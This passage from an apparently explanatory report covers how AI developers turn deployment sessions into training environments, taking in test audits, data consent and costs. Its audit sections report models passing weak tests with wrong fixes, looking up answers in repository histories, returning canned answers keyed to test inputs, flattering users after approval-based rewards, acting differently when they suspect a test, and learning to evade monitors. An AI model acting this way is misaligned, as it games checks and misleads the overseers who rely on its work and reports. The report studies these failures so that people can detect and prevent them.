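A model can explore more freely in simulation than with live users. If it solves a task once in 64 tries, the 63 failures waste computing time in simulation but would give 63 people a bad answer in live use. Dzhulgakov therefore sets a much higher minimum standard for anything shown to users, so a live model can try only small variations on what it already does. Cassano teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first, and Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top".

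Real users know things that never appear in the log, so they can give feedback that a simulated user built from it cannot. The developer at the online shop, for example, might remember the accountant's spreadsheet on the second try and complain about the columns. But people can react only to what they notice, as Kongsilp's thankful customers show, while a verifier can also check the database.

Longer tasks will slow the online loop. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and hear from users every few hours or less often. If a five-hour cycle includes an hour's wait for reactions, and that wait grows to eight hours, the cycle takes twelve hours and 60 days allows 120 updates instead of 288. Longer sessions also shrink the sample. At five million tokens a session, five billion tokens contain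 1,000 sessions instead of 50,000. Jackson and colleagues expect clearer feedback to make up for some of this, because users can judge a finished piece of work more clearly than a single edit. Cursor is now trying to shorten the cycle, but Cassano said it will have to lengthen again as tasks do. In a simulated environment, by contrast, the developer can copy the machine halfway through a long task and try the second half many times.

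The batch loop's output also stays useful for longer. A live user reacts to one answer from one model version, and training on that reaction changes that version's weights. A developer that moves to a new base model, as Cursor did with Grok 4.5, can't copy those changes across. A rebuilt environment works with any later model, at least until the models solve it every time.

Live training is better suited to differences between groups of users. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations that would be trained on feedback from those organisations' own sessions. A batch developer would need to build a separate set of environments for each organisation.

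### Whether frequent retraining can stand in for learning on the job

Some developers are shortening the batch loop instead of training on live rewards. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) describes Trajectory, a startup that adapts open models for business customers and periodically retrains them on failures from daily use. For Decagon, which makes customer-support assistants, the failures are conversations that the assistant had to hand over to a person. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes training in repeated rounds. In each round, the deployed model collects trajectories on the user's side, and a server extracts lessons from them, trains the model's weights on those lessons and sends back the new model.

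Baseten (2026), which sells services for running and training models, considers continual learning for specialised tasks "essentially solved" by such pipelines. It sees little practical difference between ten fine-tuning runs of 100,000 examples and one run of a million. That is reasonable when the examples are fixed in advance, but less so in reinforcement learning, where each run's examples depend on what the model learned in earlier runs. Baseten thinks building a model that works as an employee is a harder problem, and one that has long been disputed.

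The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and that language models don't. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, a method by which nobody would learn to play. He also found fine-tuning by reinforcement learning inadequate, because his video editors improved without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their job. He considered whether a model could use general feedback to build its own practice problems, which would be an automated batch loop, but thought it sounded "really hard". He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

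In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained for that. Patel argues that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job has a hundred such tasks, each too small to justify a training pipeline.

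Two comments on Patel's first essay accept that learning on the job matters but disagree about what it takes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that people also learn by noticing whether something went well or badly and updating. On his account, current models differ from people in degree, because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. In his view, developers can compensate by using many environments and a lot of computing power, and by sharing what one model learns with every copy. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* suggested the change might come gradually, as developers fine-tune models every week and eventually every day on more and more data from real work. He put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028.

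In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that language-model systems will learn continually, but not as humans do, much as the industry builds better airplanes without trying to build a bird. He expects memory features, better use of context and continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. On this view, developers don't need to update the weights after each session, because a product can store a note that the columns must stay in order, and the next model will follow it better than the last.

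Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case on Patel's podcast in February 2026. Training gives a model broad skills, and a context of a million tokens holds what a person would take days or weeks to read. He thought the two "may just be enough" for most of what he expects from AI. As evidence, he said that people using coding agents rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel answered that code is a special case, because the codebase already acts as a written memory. Amodei replied that this makes coding a case where everything the worker had to learn fits into the context. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve learning on the job within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted more definitely that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

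In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that environments can represent a domain only if it is *grindable* as well as verifiable, which means that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a copy that resets. A thousand agents can each have the same code repository, but they can't all test the checkout on Amazon's website, and nobody can rerun a court case or an election, whose outcome may take months. He also thinks it wasteful that models learn nothing from deployment, which he estimates uses 30–50% of a lab's computing power, and he doubts that a growing context can hold everything a worker learns over the years. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a learner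 has to keep updating, and that synthetic data is "a big mistake".

The two sides differ mainly over how many examples one lesson takes, and less over how often to retrain. TRACE used 1,280 rollouts for each capability, which is worthwhile for handling paginated lists because thousands of customers need it. No one would run that many for one accountant's column order, which a single written sentence could settle anyway. The macrophage case falls between these two. The biologist might be unable to put the distinction into words, so a note wouldn't be enough, and one laboratory may not have enough slides for a training run. Retraining more often doesn't help there. Kongsilp's models trained every night and still declined when clean lessons were scarce, although results from models that small may not apply to large ones.

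In the December essay, Patel adopts a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that agents will learn in their separate jobs and send what they learn to a central model, which absorbs it in batches. He expects diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant would rarely see something the others had missed. This arrangement would keep periodic retraining but not the environments, and it depends on agents that can already learn from a few examples.

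## Audits and incidents that show how the loop goes wrong

The batch loop's main advantage over live feedback is that its verifier scores attempts more reliably than users do. Several audits in 2026 found that verifiers for coding tasks are often wrong, even when they come from real bug fixes.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

A software training task usually has a written issue, a set of tests and a *gold patch*, the change that fixed the problem. Builders normally keep a task if its tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. Wu and colleagues filter Terminal-Universe's tests in a similar way. This check shows that the tests can tell broken code from one correct fix, but it doesn't include running them on a wrong fix.

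*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 21,099 tasks from three public collections, of which 17,861 passed the usual check. An agent with the gold patch, the tests and a command line then wrote plausible wrong fixes and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks, or 30% of those that passed the check, a wrong fix earned the full reward. In an example from Snowflake, whose researchers led the work, the task is to rename EnumMeta to EnumType in a project, as Python had done. The tests check only that a program can import something called EnumType, so a one-line alias that renames nothing passes all 20.

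The agent rejected another 4,028 tasks because their tests were too restrictive or checked the wrong thing, and 926 because the gold patch didn't fix the issue. In 1,233 tasks the tests required something that wasn't in the issue, so the agent rewrote the issue. That left 7,500 usable tasks.

Liu and colleagues then trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, changing only the tasks, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. One copy trained on 7,500 tasks that passed the audit, and another on 7,500 that passed the usual check but failed the audit. The first copy scored higher at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 points. This gap probably overstates the benefit of filtering, because every task in the comparison set had failed the audit, whereas 42% of an unfiltered pool would have passed.

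The second comparison is cleaner. The agent wrote stricter tests for most of the tasks whose tests had accepted wrong fixes, and Liu and colleagues trained on 4,889 of these tasks with the old tests and again with the new ones. The model scored 59.1% after 200 training steps with the stricter tests, but never above 55.5% in 350 steps with the old ones. It seemed to learn faster with the old tests, solving 40.9% of its training tasks on all eight attempts by step 250, compared with 29.0% with the stricter tests. But some of its solutions passed the old tests without fixing the bug.

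Most of these comparisons use one training run per condition, so it isn't clear how much the gaps would vary if Snowflake repeated the runs. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, also cites a preregistered experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. Short exercises may offer fewer shortcuts than whole repositories.

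The share of tasks found to have weak tests also depends on which model attacks them. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan found that Claude Sonnet 4 could get a wrong fix past the tests in 22.4% of tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 57.8%. Both models saw part of the gold patch. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 32.0% of tasks. Developers should therefore attack a rebuilt environment's tests again before reusing it for a stronger model.

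Repairs also need to be checked. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong fixes, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result failed on the correct fix. In one run, a judge model reported that the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 tasks, but Rajan ran the tests and confirmed only one.

### What a model learns from a weak test

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard task. It works honestly on 90 of them and passes 9. On the other 10 it uses a shortcut that the tests accept, and all 10 pass. The average score is 0.19. Honest attempts average 0.09 below that, and shortcuts 0.81 above it, so training makes the shortcut much more likely and, on balance, discourages honest work.

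On an easy task, where honest attempts pass 90% of the time, the shortcut scores only 0.09 above average, so the incentive to take it is nine times weaker than on the hard task. This is a problem for the batch loop, because tasks built from an agent's failures are mostly hard. The online loop has a similar problem, as Composer's deliberate invalid tool calls showed.

Training images for coding tasks usually include the repository's full version history, which contains the real fix. When Snowflake trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing the history, the share of attempts that searched it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

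Liu and colleagues now delete the later history and block network access in both training and testing. They measured the effect with a 27-billion-parameter model on 60 trials from SWE-bench Pro. In the default setup, the model looked up the answer in 19 trials and solved 39. In the closed setup, it solved 30, and they found no trials where it looked up the answer. Someone who rebuilds a customer's repository from its latest copy could also leave the answers in it.

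### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite error. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 struggled with. Even so, the faulty ones make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

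In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task is to add support for Python type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the request, so any solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and its tests cover all three although the description mentions only one.

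A model that trains on such a task gets zero for correct work and a reward for guessing or remembering the hidden detail. OpenAI saw something like this in testing, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one task from the Django project, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced it around version 4.1.

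OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes an independent audit that found 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an agent-assisted review found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 34.1% broken. The best pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that are too easy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, and Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

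OpenAI blames how the tests were written. A programmer testing a finished change wants to check that change and has no reason to allow for other solutions. Someone who writes a verifier from a recorded session is in the same position. For the online shop's export, a test might look for the loop that the first agent added and reject an agent that requested all the orders from the payment company at once.

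The benchmark's maintainers have since repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then searched 100 tasks from the repaired version for wrong fixes that pass the tests, and found them in 23. In one, a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments rejected only the two that the tests tried. Rajan now has a test for each of the 23 tasks that blocks the wrong fixes.

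### When users' approval is the reward

Many requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check, so developers also use people's reactions as a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this contributed to a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

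The release was an example of the batch loop, because OpenAI trained the new version before deploying it. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes that made better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

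Changes that pass separately can fail together. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins as long as approval makes up less than about 29% of the total weight. If two changes each shift 15% of the weight to approval, the honest answer still wins after either one, but the flattering answer wins after both.

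OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. The A/B result was weak reassurance, because the test measured roughly what the new reward had trained the model to produce. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the model.

By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Having a single dated release to undo helped. In a loop that updates every five hours, the same drift might be spread over dozens of versions, with little increase in flattery from one to the next.

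OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers. Its account gives no sycophancy scores for the old or new version, so outsiders can't tell how well the changes worked.

### Models that notice the simulation

Cassano told Sequoia Capital that models sometimes detect a fake environment and behave differently there. He gave no figures, but other researchers have measured how often models recognise or suspect a test.

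As well as asking GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, Williams and colleagues had another model read its reasoning for signs that it was thinking about who was checking its work. They found such signs in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of conversations from two groups of alignment tests. The model that sorted tests from real use relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. A rebuilt session can avoid those cues by using the customer's own words. (The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.)

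Agents encounter other cues when they start using the tools. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) followed a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute involving an Anthropic model. In more than half of their runs in simulated environments, most of the models tested considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. All of them except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and a single run often contained both statements. The investigation warns that a model that recognizes the simulation may misbehave more than it would in real use, so the tests may overstate the risk.

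These figures show that models suspect simulations, but they don't support Cassano's claim that suspicion changes what a model does. Williams and colleagues come closer to showing that. According to their grader model, awareness of being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments.

A developer may not notice the problem in its own results. If the training environments and the held-out tests come from the same builder, they share cues, so a model that has learned to behave differently on fake machines will do so in both. The cues disappear only in real use.

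The usual remedy is to copy more of the real product. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes running tasks from the institute's own Claude Code sessions inside a test environment, which helps separate whether the task or the surroundings make the model suspect a test. Some suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, because dangerous tasks rarely occur in ordinary use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) goes further and runs the tested model in the real harness. For replayed chats, Williams and colleagues found that awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real conversations on all three of their measures. Testing whether realistic training environments also improve behavior after release would require a separate experiment, with one model trained in the realistic version and another in the crude one.

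### Training on the failures a developer has caught

A developer training a model to avoid known misbehavior can use only the cases someone has detected. Suppose 10 sessions in 1,000 involve misbehavior and a monitor catches 8 of them. If training removes those 8, 2 remain. If training instead removes 4 and changes the other 4 into forms the monitor misses, 6 remain. The monitor reports none in either case, so the developer can't use it to tell which happened.

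Rajan cites studies in which models learned to get past monitors during reinforcement learning. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that training can select for concealment even if the model doesn't intend it.

A developer can test for this by keeping some kinds of failure, and a second way of detecting failures, out of training. If the trained kinds fall by 90% and the reserved kinds fall as well, training has probably fixed a common cause. If the reserved kinds stay level or rise, the model may only have learned what the first monitor looks for. The test also needs new sessions, because the old ones contain only the previous model's misbehavior.

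Williams and colleagues do part of this by auditing new conversations after each release for kinds of misbehavior that aren't on their list. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's conversations. Their audit of simulated conversations would also have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but calculator hacking is only one behavior, and a fairly common one. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of a million will include no example of it.

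A detector's training examples also matter. *hacktrace* (2026) compared detectors trained to recognise shortcuts that had succeeded with detectors trained to recognise any attempt at one. Each detector was scored on how often it ranked a shortcut above honest work, where 0.5 is guessing. On problems where the model could edit the tests, the first group scored 0.13 to 0.65 on attempts, and the second scored 0.96 to 0.998. A developer who labels only the failures that did damage may therefore train a detector that misses the same behavior when the shortcut fails.

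### Learning from earlier models' traces

Most traces record what an earlier model did, so its mistakes can end up in the next model's training data. Rajan examined this in the 5,016 sessions used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its builders had kept each session because the resulting code passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the correct fixes, and another model reviewed them and judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. One wrong patch detected the random numbers that the tests used and returned prewritten answers from a table. A model trained to imitate this session learns the trick without being rewarded for it.

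The rate was 5.4% in a second collection and 2.3% in a newer one from NVIDIA. No person labeled the cases. A second model gave the same label to 56 of the 60 and labeled another 32 wrong. Rajan later extended the search of the first collection to 324 wrong fixes and produced working tests that reject 290 of them, but did not train a model on the repaired data.

Harmless habits can spread in the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' mentions of goblins and other creatures to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, which happened to favor metaphors about creatures. The trained model used them more, some of its answers became SFT data, and the habit spread to other personalities. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, Nerdy answers were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate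 in other answers. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which works for a habit that developers can find by searching for specific words.

Researchers have studied a more general problem, *model collapse*, in which models trained on their predecessors' output gradually lose rare cases and variety. Suppose one trace in 10,000 shows a rare skill, and the next model trains on 10,000 traces. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows the skill, and if the new model can't perform it, later traces won't show it either. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites work showing that collapse can be avoided by adding new data to the old data instead of replacing it. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how severe the effect is in realistic training.

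The early stages of collapse can be hard to see. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), models trained repeatedly on generated data kept stable scores on standard tests while their predictions were already becoming less varied. Reducing the share of generated data when variety fell kept the models stable across repeated runs.

None of these collapse studies used agents' traces. The batch loop is also partly protected, because its requests keep coming from people and a rebuilt environment lets each new model find its own solution. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model to imitate the old solutions, or has a model write both the tasks and the answers.

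A model can also lose the ability to solve tasks within one training run. Liu and colleagues stopped training on any task that their model solved on all eight attempts, and counted it as solved. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 8.6 points in the 200 steps after its peak, while its training reward hardly moved. When they retested the retired tasks, the average reward had dropped from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. A 9-billion-parameter model with the same tasks forgot almost nothing, so the smaller model may have lacked the capacity to retain everything. Snowflake recommends rechecking retired tasks during long runs. A developer that keeps its rebuilt environments can also use them to recheck old tasks with every new model.

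## Limits on supply: consent, cost and substitutes for deployment data

A developer can rebuild a session only with permission to use it. The large AI companies train on sessions from many individual users but exclude most business sessions, so the traces that enter the batch loop are a selected subset of the traffic even before filtering.

### Whose sessions the companies may train on

Until August 2025, Anthropic made a point of not training on its users' conversations. It then began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans for permission, which covers new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The Open University of Catalonia's article *Anthropic da un giro en la privacidad* describes the change as training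 by default, in line with OpenAI and Google, whereas Anthropic presents it as a choice. Anthropic has revised its privacy policy twice in 2026, most recently on July 8, but its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists no change to this choice.

OpenAI trains on individuals' ChatGPT and Codex sessions unless they opt out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). GitHub adopted the same rule for individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, on April 24, 2026 (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows training on code, prompts and editor actions when a setting called Privacy Mode is off, and its *Privacy and data* rules out training on code when the setting is on. In the table below, Cursor's retention period comes from Slack's *Cursor*, a listing for Slack customers, and the Google entry relies on UOC's article,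 which covers only consumer chats.

| Company | Customers | Training on their sessions | How long the company keeps the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code | Only with the user's permission | Five years with permission, 30 days without |
| Anthropic | Work, government and education plans, API | No | Separate commercial terms |
| OpenAI | Individuals using ChatGPT or Codex | On unless the user opts out | No fixed period; deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions |
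| OpenAI | Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, API | Off unless the organisation opts in | Separate business terms |
| Google | Consumer chats | On by default | – |
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+ plans | On unless the user opts out | No stated period |
| GitHub Copilot | Business and Enterprise plans | No | Data Protection Agreement |
| Cursor | Individuals | Yes if Privacy Mode is off | While the account is active, or as long as Cursor needs it |
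| Cursor | Teams and Enterprise plans | Off by default, and administrators can lock the setting | None for most models while Privacy Mode is on |

Rating a ChatGPT response can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If the user presses thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Developers may therefore receive more of the failures that users notice and report than of those they put up with, which adds to the bias in any log of failures.

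The permissions also cover different parts of a session. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) excludes the raw content of connectors, the links through which Claude reads outside services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies that content into the conversation. If the online shop's agent had fetched its orders through a connector, a builder reconstructing the session would have the complaint and the fix but not the payment service's responses.

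GitHub collects file names, repository structure and the code around the cursor, but it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored copies. OpenAI has a separate Codex setting that lets it train on full environments. With that kind of permission, developers could use the files that an agent never opened, which they otherwise have to invent when they reconstruct an environment.

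### Why business sessions are mostly missing

Business sessions are often the most useful, because employees use agents for long tasks on internal systems. Barber and Denain found that enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, are a major growth area among the environments labs buy.

Users usually have no right to give away the material in a deployment trace. An engineer at a bank doesn't own the bank's code, and the bank has little reason to improve a tool that its competitors also use. Business customers therefore settle by contract what the vendor may do with their data. Anthropic acts in some cases as a *data processor* for its commercial customers, which under European law means it may handle personal data only on the customer's instructions. Customers also restrict their own staff. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data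 Usage Policy* requires people at the university to use university-managed Copilot licences for university code. They may use a personal plan only with training switched off and prior written approval.

Developers still get some data from business customers. OpenAI, for example, lets API customers share their traffic, evaluation data and fine-tuning data, which it uses to measure quality and inform later training. But the organisations that volunteer may not resemble the rest.

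Suppose a product handles 1,000 sessions, of which 600 are business sessions that fail 20% of the time and 400 are consumer sessions that fail 10% of the time. There are 160 failures. If 70% of consumers allow training and no business does, the developer can use 28 of them, or 17.5%, and none from business sessions, which fail more often. Reweighting can't fix this, just as it can't fix the absence of requests that people have stopped making.

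These boundaries also depend on who owns the company and what it launches next. *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Cursor's code-hosting service, Origin, was on by default for paid plans, although Cursor had published no data terms for it. At the end of that month, Cursor removed its explanation of how it handles the plain text of customers' code during indexing, according to *Provision record* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor's engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched a personal agent that Cursor was building. The problem led staff to check whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training. The investigation alone doesn't establish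 that any data did.

### Cleaning a trace without breaking the task

A trace can be unsafe to train on even with permission. The online shop's session might contain the secret key for the payment service, the names and addresses of customers whose orders the agent printed, and the shop's code. Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI all describe, in general terms, steps to remove or reduce personal or sensitive data.

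The secret key is the easiest to deal with. The builder swaps it for a dummy key and makes the stand-in payment service accept the dummy. If the builder only deletes the key, every attempt fails at login and the model learns nothing.

Names are harder to replace because programs use them. A customer must have the same false name in the order file, the database and the expected output, or a correct solution will fail the test. The replacement can also remove the bug. Suppose the export crashes on a customer called O'Brien because the apostrophe ends a piece of text too early. If the filter turns O'Brien into Smith, the code works without a fix, and the usual check that a test fails on the original code will reject the task. Card numbers have a similar problem because their last digit is calculated from the others, so a random replacement will usually be invalid.

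Proprietary code cannot be swapped for a harmless placeholder, because the code makes up most of the environment. A builder can rename functions and strip comments, but the code still contains the logic that makes it valuable to its owner, such as a shop's pricing rule. The builder can instead drop the session, get explicit permission to use the code, or write a different program with the same kind of fault.

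Filters also miss some secrets. If a filter catches 99% of secrets and each session contains ten, about one session in ten still contains at least one after filtering. Across 100,000 sessions, the filter would miss roughly 10,000 secrets, and several generations of models may run each environment thousands of times.

A repository's version history makes this worse because it can keep secrets that users have deleted from the current files. Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool, uploaded users' entire repositories, including their histories, to cloud storage, according to Playtech's *Grok Build a încărcat codul complet al utilizatorilor în cloud*, a Romanian summary of an investigation by The Verge. An independent researcher recovered deleted passwords and keys from the histories, as well as the contents of a file that the agent had been told not to open. Switching off data retention for training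 didn't stop the uploads. The company disabled the upload feature, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data.

A complete upload of that kind would be ideal for reconstruction, so it needs careful handling. Deleting the history removes old secrets and the later fix that a model might look up, but also rules out tasks such as finding the change that introduced a bug.

Removing a customer's identity makes it harder to tell later which sessions belong together. Developers need to know this to keep a customer's projects from appearing in both training and testing, or to combine several sessions from one workspace. A random project number would keep the sessions grouped, but it would also keep a link to the customer. That link would let a developer find and retire an environment after someone deletes the original chat. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified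 them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. A rebuilt environment can outlast the session by years, and the consumer terms above don't cover what happens to it after a deletion.

### Summaries of failures and training for one customer

A developer can avoid storing the session by recording only a summary of what went wrong. For example, "The agent treated the first page of a list as the whole list" contains no key, name or code, and a generator like TRACE's can build environments from it. The developer could also wait until, say, 20 customers have had the same failure before writing the summary, so that it doesn't describe any one of them.

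This method keeps common failures but loses unusual ones. The apostrophe in "O'Brien" would appear in a summary only if the writer understood that it mattered. A summary also can't be replayed to check whether the diagnosis was right. In the shop's session, a summary written after the agent's first answer would have recorded the wrong cause, a time-zone error.

Summarizing the data does not remove the need for permission either. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* rules out using business data by default for "training or improving our models". On a plain reading, this covers using a summary of that data to design a training environment.

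Another option is to train a model for the customer whose sessions are used. Trajectory, the startup that retrains open models on failures from its customers' daily use, sells this kind of service. Permission is much simpler to get because the company that supplies the data gets the better model. The builder can also leave the code as it is, provided the environment and the weights stay with that customer.

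A company may have too few traces to build the tasks it needs. At *Trace2Eval*'s strict rate of one task per 155 traces, a company with 2,000 sessions a month would get about 13 tasks a month and need more than six years to collect 1,000. At Terminal-Universe's looser rate of one workspace per five traces, it would collect 1,000 workspaces in two and a half months. A support company with thousands of similar conversations a day probably has enough traces, but a twenty-person software firm doesn't and may do better with written instructions.

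### What environments cost to buy

Developers who can't use customers' sessions can pay people to make tasks. Most of the public evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people. Many of them worked at labs that buy environments or startups that sell them, and they reported the prices they remembered or chose to disclose.

| Item | Reported price |
| --- | --- |
| One task | $200 to $2,000; $20,000 in rare cases |
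| A copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, an AI and chip research firm, which reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of such copies for ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, that comes to several million dollars. Developers reuse the copies for later models and also train on logs of earlier runs. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is much less than the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026.

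The interviewees' main bottleneck was quality control at scale. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Another interviewee complained that most copies of websites are buggy and useless because people generate them carelessly with AI.

A bad task also wastes the computing power a developer spends on it. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of about $2,400 per task from Mechanize, which sells environments and so benefits if buyers distrust cheap ones. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts difficult tasks at about 100,000 tokens per attempt, which cost $1.50 at the public price of the model Grok 4. If a developer returns to each task five times and makes 64 attempts each time, the 320 attempts cost $480. If attempts become five times longer, they cost $2,400. A lab's own cost should be lower than the public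 price, so this is probably an upper estimate.

With fewer attempts, the task itself is the larger expense. The earlier 60-day example turned 14.4 million sessions into 93,000 tasks and made 64 attempts at each. At $1.50 per attempt, the computing would cost about $9 million, while buying 93,000 tasks would cost $19 million to $186 million. A developer with usable logs could save much of the purchase cost but would still have to pay for rebuilding. In SWE-bench Pro, engineers spent about 50 minutes on each task they repaired or retired, which at $100 an hour is $84 per task for quality control alone.

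Barber and Denain mention Cursor among the labs that can use their users' data to build training tasks in-house, though Cursor hasn't said whether it does. They also see labs partnering with software companies, which know their own products' unusual cases and could supply realistic tasks without handing over customers' sessions.

### Building tasks from source code alone

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, avoid both the permission and the price by using open-source code. The team, led from Xiaomi, made 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 codebases without relying on bug reports, recorded changes, documentation or existing tests. The method resembles Cursor's feature deletion, except that Cursor's version needs a codebase with good tests and this one writes its own:

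1. An agent finds a feature that a user of the program can reach and observe, and removes its core code.
2. It writes a task that describes the inputs, the required behavior and the public interface, and leaves the internal design to the solver.
3. It runs the original code on many inputs and turns the results into tests. A second pass deletes checks that the task description doesn't justify, such as exact wording or incidental ordering.
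4. The tests run in six fresh containers. Both runs without the feature must fail, and all four with the original code must pass.
5. Other agents attack the task. One searches for leftover copies of the deleted code, and another reviews four attempted solutions to see whether the tests judged them correctly. A strong model must then both pass and fail the task at least once.

The median solution changes 142 lines, so these tasks are closer in size to CursorBench's than to SWE-bench's.

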